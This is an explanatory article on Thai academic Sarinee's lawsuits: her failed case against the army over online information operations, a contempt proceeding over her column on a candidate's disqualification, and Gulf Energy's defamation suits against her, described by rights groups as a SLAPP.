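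In March 2021 Sarinee sued the Royal Thai Army and its commander. Her co-plaintiffs were Yingcheep Atchanont of iLaw, a non-profit that had also campaigned against the 2016 amendments, and the television host Winyu Wongsurawat. The three accused the army of attacking them through information operations (IO), organised online campaigns to discredit its critics. They were the first Thai citizens to sue the military over political IO, according to Bangkok Post's *Court dismisses political persecution case* (2025).

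The three asked the Central Administrative Court to order the army to stop its operations against them, take their names off its list of targets, and apologise publicly in various media for seven days. Their evidence included documents ordering soldiers to conduct information operations. According to Bangkok Post's *Court lifts veil on army's IO ops* (2025), they also relied on reports from Twitter, which in 2020 had removed 926 accounts it linked to the army.

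The court took more than four and a half years to decide. On 30 October 2025 it ruled that the army must not run such campaigns against Thai citizens, because doing so was unlawful and violated their rights. It also found that the army had IO units and that the plaintiffs' documents were genuine. The army had called the documents fake, citing an internal investigation that found no leak.

But the court dismissed the case. According to Prachatai English, it accepted that the units did only public relations work and that the army could collect public social media posts. It also held that the army had not singled out the plaintiffs, since its list included a state media agency that had covered the government negatively. Above all, it found that the accounts that had attacked the plaintiffs could not be traced to the army and might have been run by volunteers.

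The point about the state media agency is weak, because a list can have several targets and the army can still attack each of them. The difficulty of tracing the accounts is more serious. The plaintiffs had used Twitter's reports to link many of the fake accounts that attacked them to the army, but the court still found the link unproven. An ordinary user has almost no way to find out who controls an anonymous account, since the platform holds the connection records and the army holds its own orders. The court's standard of proof may therefore be very hard for any private citizen to meet.

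Yingcheep called the findings "an important development" and said that the three might appeal, because the court had accepted some of their evidence. It is unclear whether they did. Thailand's National Human Rights Commission also concluded in 2025 that security agencies had kept a watchlist of dissidents and used IO against them. The army had earlier told a parliamentary committee that it did not commission influencers, and described its relationship with them as "mind-to-mind communication".

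Two other women had more success in June 2026. Angkhana Neelaphaijit, a former member of the commission, and Anchana Heemmina, founder of the human rights group Duay Jai, had sued in November 2020 over a smear campaign by the Internal Security Operations Command (ISOC), a security agency under the prime minister. The Court of Appeal found that people affiliated with ISOC's command in the southern border provinces were responsible, and treated their conduct as misconduct by a state institution. It ordered ISOC to remove the harmful material within seven days and to pay Angkhana 120,000 baht and Anchana 90,000. Human Rights Foundation's *Thailand's Disinformation Operations* (2026) called this the first time a Thai court had held ISOC legally responsible for such a campaign.

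The ruling concerned a different agency, so it did not settle anything for Sarinee. The evidence also differed. ISOC had shared the women's photographs online under misleading headlines, and the court could connect the campaign to a particular regional command. Sarinee and her co-plaintiffs had genuine army orders and many hostile accounts, but could not prove that the people running those accounts were following the orders.

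## What legal cases did her writing bring?

Sarinee was a plaintiff in the suit against the army and the defendant in two other cases, one over a newspaper column and the other over a Facebook post.

### The builder and the media ban

The column appeared in Krungthep Turakij on 14 May 2019, under a title that translates as "Perils of Excessive Rule of Law (revisited)". It criticised a ruling by the Supreme Court's Election Cases Division on 19 March, five days before a general election. The court had disqualified Pubate Henlod, a candidate in Sakon Nakhon province for the Future Forward Party, a new party opposed to military rule. Thailand's 2017 constitution bars anyone who owns or holds shares in a newspaper or mass media business from running for parliament.

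Pubate was a partner in a construction firm, Mars Engineering and Service. When a Thai firm registers, it lists its "objectives", the kinds of business it may carry on, and many founders use a standard form. The form Pubate's firm used had around 80 objectives, and No. 43 covered radio, television and newspapers. The court concluded from this entry that he was a media owner.

Sarinee called the interpretation "careless" and "extremely dangerous". She thought the court had assumed that an objective was the same as an actual business operation, without considering what the firm did or what the law was for. She called this "excessive rule of law", meaning that the letter of a law was applied while its intention was ignored. The Bangkok Post reported that she also applied the court's logic to investors. Most companies, including those on the stock exchange, register with the same kind of form,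 so a candidate who had bought listed shares, or put money into a fund that held them, might be disqualified too.

Her best point is the one about investors. The ban presumably exists to stop politicians from controlling the news about themselves, but a builder who has filled in a standard form doesn't control any news. The court's approach has a practical advantage, since a registration form is much easier to check than a firm's real activities. But if a large share of business owners and investors would fail the test, whoever brings the complaints can choose which of many candidates to remove.

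### The secretary's complaint

On 16 August 2019 the division's secretary, Supradit Jeensawake, recommended contempt proceedings in a memorandum to its chief, who approved them. Sarinee received a summons on 25 August. The case also named Yuttana Nuanjarut, a news editor at the paper. Within days Prachatai English reported that the column was no longer on the newspaper's website.

Supradit objected mainly to two Thai words. One was *muk-ngai*, "careless". The other, *ta-phud-ta-phu*, is harder to translate. The legal aid group Thai Lawyers for Human Rights chose "unremitting", while iLaw's *Sarinee* (2019), an online record of the case, uses "stubborn". Supradit quoted a Thai dictionary's definitions of both and argued that the words were not academic language and served only to disparage. He also asked how Sarinee could know that the court had been careless.

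A reader can judge the reasoning in a ruling without knowing what the judges were thinking. Supradit also accepted Sarinee's main factual point in the memorandum, that Pubate's firm did not in practice run any newspaper or media business. The dispute was therefore about how rudely a columnist could describe the court's treatment of the firm.

### What Section 32(2) covers

Supradit relied on Section 32(2) of the Civil Procedure Code, which deals with contempt in newspapers and other printed matter. Thai Lawyers for Human Rights' *Contempt of Court over critics of decision on MP’s media shareholding* (2019) quotes the section in English. It applies to material published "during a trial of a case up to final judgement". The material must also be intended to influence the public, the court, a party or a witness, and must appear likely to make the case unfair. The section gives four examples:

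- misrepresenting the facts of the case
- reporting or commenting on the proceedings in a biased and inaccurate way
- commenting unfairly on how a party has conducted the case, or on the evidence or character of a party or witness
- encouraging somebody to commit perjury

Authors, editors and publishers are liable whether or not they knew what the material contained, so an editor could face the same accusation as the columnist. The maximum penalty was six months in prison and a fine of 500 baht, about US$16.

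Pubate's case had ended eight weeks before the column appeared, but Supradit argued that the column could still influence "other future court trials" about the right to stand for parliament, where the same issue might come up. Thai Lawyers for Human Rights replied that the section covers only a case still being tried and does not mention future ones. Even a biased or unfair column could not have been contempt under this section, because there was no longer a trial for it to prejudice.

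The lawyers had a much stronger argument. Supradit's concern had some basis, since by August the Constitutional Court was considering media-share cases against Future Forward's leader, Thanathorn Juangroongruangkit, and 32 other MPs. But those cases were in a different court, and the column was about Pubate's case. Supradit's reading would also leave hardly any safe time to criticise a ruling, because most legal questions can come up again. Thai Lawyers for Human Rights warned that this reading could lead to gagging orders on the press over cases that had already closed.

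Supradit also called the column inaccurate, arguing that the law gave the division authority to rule on candidates' qualifications. The lawyers pointed out that Sarinee had never denied this authority; she had complained about how the division used it. The section's example of unfair comment protects parties and witnesses but not judges, which further weakened his charge of unfair criticism, though the lawyers did not raise this point.

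The same week that Sarinee heard from a court, the Constitutional Court's office asked another critic, the political scientist Kovit Wongsurawat, to give a statement about a tweet. He had described the court as beyond "thick-skinned" for suspending Thanathorn from parliament but not the 32 MPs, most of whom belonged to the governing coalition. The court said it had treated them differently because the Election Commission had already examined the case against Thanathorn, whereas the other cases had come directly to the court.

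### The offer to apologise

Prachatai's *Election Cases Division* (2019) reported that Sarinee's first hearing, on 9 September, made no progress because Yuttana was absent. According to iLaw, he had not received his summons. The court set new dates of 26 September and 1 October.

On 26 September Sarinee's lawyer said that she had not intended any contempt and was willing to apologise if some of her wording was inappropriate. The offer was limited to her wording and did not extend to her argument about objectives. Yuttana offered to publish an apology in the newspaper. The judges thought the two sides were close to an agreement and told them to discuss an apology and changes to the column. Sarinee and Yuttana had to submit the two texts by 7 October, and the court would give its order on 11 October.

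It is unclear what the court ordered. iLaw last updated its record a week after that date and still listed the case as on trial. A settlement seems most likely, given how far the talks had gone.

The talks also suggest that the case was mainly about the court's dignity, which an apology and softer wording would have repaired. Section 32(2) exists to keep trials fair, but editing a five-month-old column could not have made any trial fairer. The court was also badly placed to judge the matter, because the division Sarinee had criticised would decide whether her criticism was unfair.

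### Gulf Energy's two suits

The second case began with a Facebook post on 19 April 2023, in which Sarinee wrote about the rising cost of electricity and the concentration of power plants among a few owners. She drew on her own research and included excerpts from an article she had written for The Momentum, a Thai online magazine. Part of the post concerned a tender for independent power producers, private companies that build power plants and sell the electricity to the state utility. The only winner was Gulf Energy Development, the country's largest private producer of gas-fired and renewable power for that utility.

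Accounts of what she alleged differ slightly. Scholars at Risk, a network that defends academics, says she alleged that Gulf may have won the bid by fraud. Prachatai says she wrote about the bid and about a lawsuit that followed a complaint by the state utility's labour union. The union had told a committee that monitors public spending that the bid may have been fraudulent. If Prachatai is right, Sarinee was repeating the union's suspicion. That makes her post look more like reporting, although repeating an allegation can still damage a company's reputation.

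Gulf sued her for defamation in criminal and civil court, and she received the summonses on 26 and 27 May. Gulf demanded 100 million baht (about US$2.75 million) in the civil suit. In Thailand, a private company can bring a criminal defamation case itself, and a court then decides whether to accept it. The maximum penalty is two years in prison and a fine of 200,000 baht, according to Fortify Rights (2021).

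Article 329(3) of the Thai Criminal Code protects fair comment made in good faith on matters open to public criticism. In October 2020 an appeal court used this exemption to overturn the conviction of Suchanee Cloitre, who had tweeted about the poultry company Thammakaset, according to the human rights federation FIDH. Sarinee could have made a similar defence, since the price of electricity affects every household. The suspicion of fraud would have been harder to defend as comment, because whether somebody rigged a tender is a question of fact.

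Sarinee and Gulf reached what Scholars at Risk calls "a compromise", and Gulf withdrew both suits, so no judge examined what she had written about the tender. The terms are unclear, including whether she apologised, changed the post or promised anything about future writing. The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence of who was right, but it spared her a possible prison sentence and a ruinous debt.

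Another defendant, Treerat Sirichantaropas of the Thai Sang Thai party, said he would use his trial to ask the court for all the documents about the contract between Gulf and the government, and then publish them. Gulf had sued him over a press conference in October 2022, where he and a colleague said that Thailand was producing 60% more power than it used, when the normal reserve was about 20% above peak demand. They also asked why the government had signed contracts for so much power. His plan is probably easier for a politician than for an independent researcher facing a claim for 100 million baht.

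### Why rights groups call it a SLAPP

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which keeps a database of attacks on people who criticise companies, lists Gulf's case against Sarinee as a SLAPP, or strategic lawsuit against public participation. A company can benefit from such a suit without winning it, because the defendant has to find a lawyer, attend hearings and live with the possibility of prison or bankruptcy, and other critics who see this become more careful. Scholars at Risk objected to the case, arguing that even unsuccessful suits can be "financially and professionally devastating" and can discourage academics across a whole field from speaking.

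The clearest Thai example is the company Thammakaset. Fortify Rights counted at least 37 complaints by the company against 22 human rights defenders since 2016 and found that Thammakaset had lost almost all of them. One of the 22 was Angkhana Neelaphaijit, who later won her own case against ISOC. The suits did harm even when they failed. Thammakaset accused Ngamsuk Ruttanasatain of sharing a news release on a university Facebook page. A criminal court dismissed the complaint after two days of preliminary hearings, but the company appealed, and the case lasted more than two years.

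Gulf's record is less conclusive. By June 2023 it had sued seven people, including Sarinee. One of them, the publisher Thanapol Eawsakul, had only shared a Facebook post in which an MP described being sued by Gulf, and the company sought 50 million baht from him. That suit is hard to explain except as a warning to others. But Gulf also sued Warong Dechgitvigrom, the leader of a far-right party, so it was not only pursuing one political camp. And because Gulf settled with Sarinee, her case lacks a court ruling like those that make Thammakaset's pattern clear.

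Gulf has said that its critics' statements harmed its reputation and business interests, according to a Thai Examiner report on a later dispute over electricity prices. That concern is reasonable for a company accused of winning a public tender by fraud, since Gulf depends on government contracts and investors. A civil suit is a legitimate way to answer a false accusation. The criminal suit is harder to justify, because the threat of prison neither corrects the record nor compensates the company. The size of the civil claim also counts against Gulf, since few researchers could pay 100 million baht. Outsiders can't be sure of Gulf's motive, but a criminal suit combined with a claim that large would frighten most writers, whether or not Gulf intended it to.

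Rights groups are still fighting such prosecutions. On 20 November 2026, the International Commission of Jurists and Lawyers' Rights Watch Canada submitted a joint brief in a criminal defamation case against the journalist Kowit Phothisan.

Gulf has continued to sue. In 2025 it brought criminal defamation cases against three People's Party politicians over their criticism of energy policy, claiming 100 million baht from each, according to Prachatai. The party's leader, Natthaphong Ruengpanyawut, pleaded not guilty on 16 February 2026, and The Nation's *Natthaphong pleads innocence in GULF defamation case* (2026) reported that witnesses were due to testify in October.
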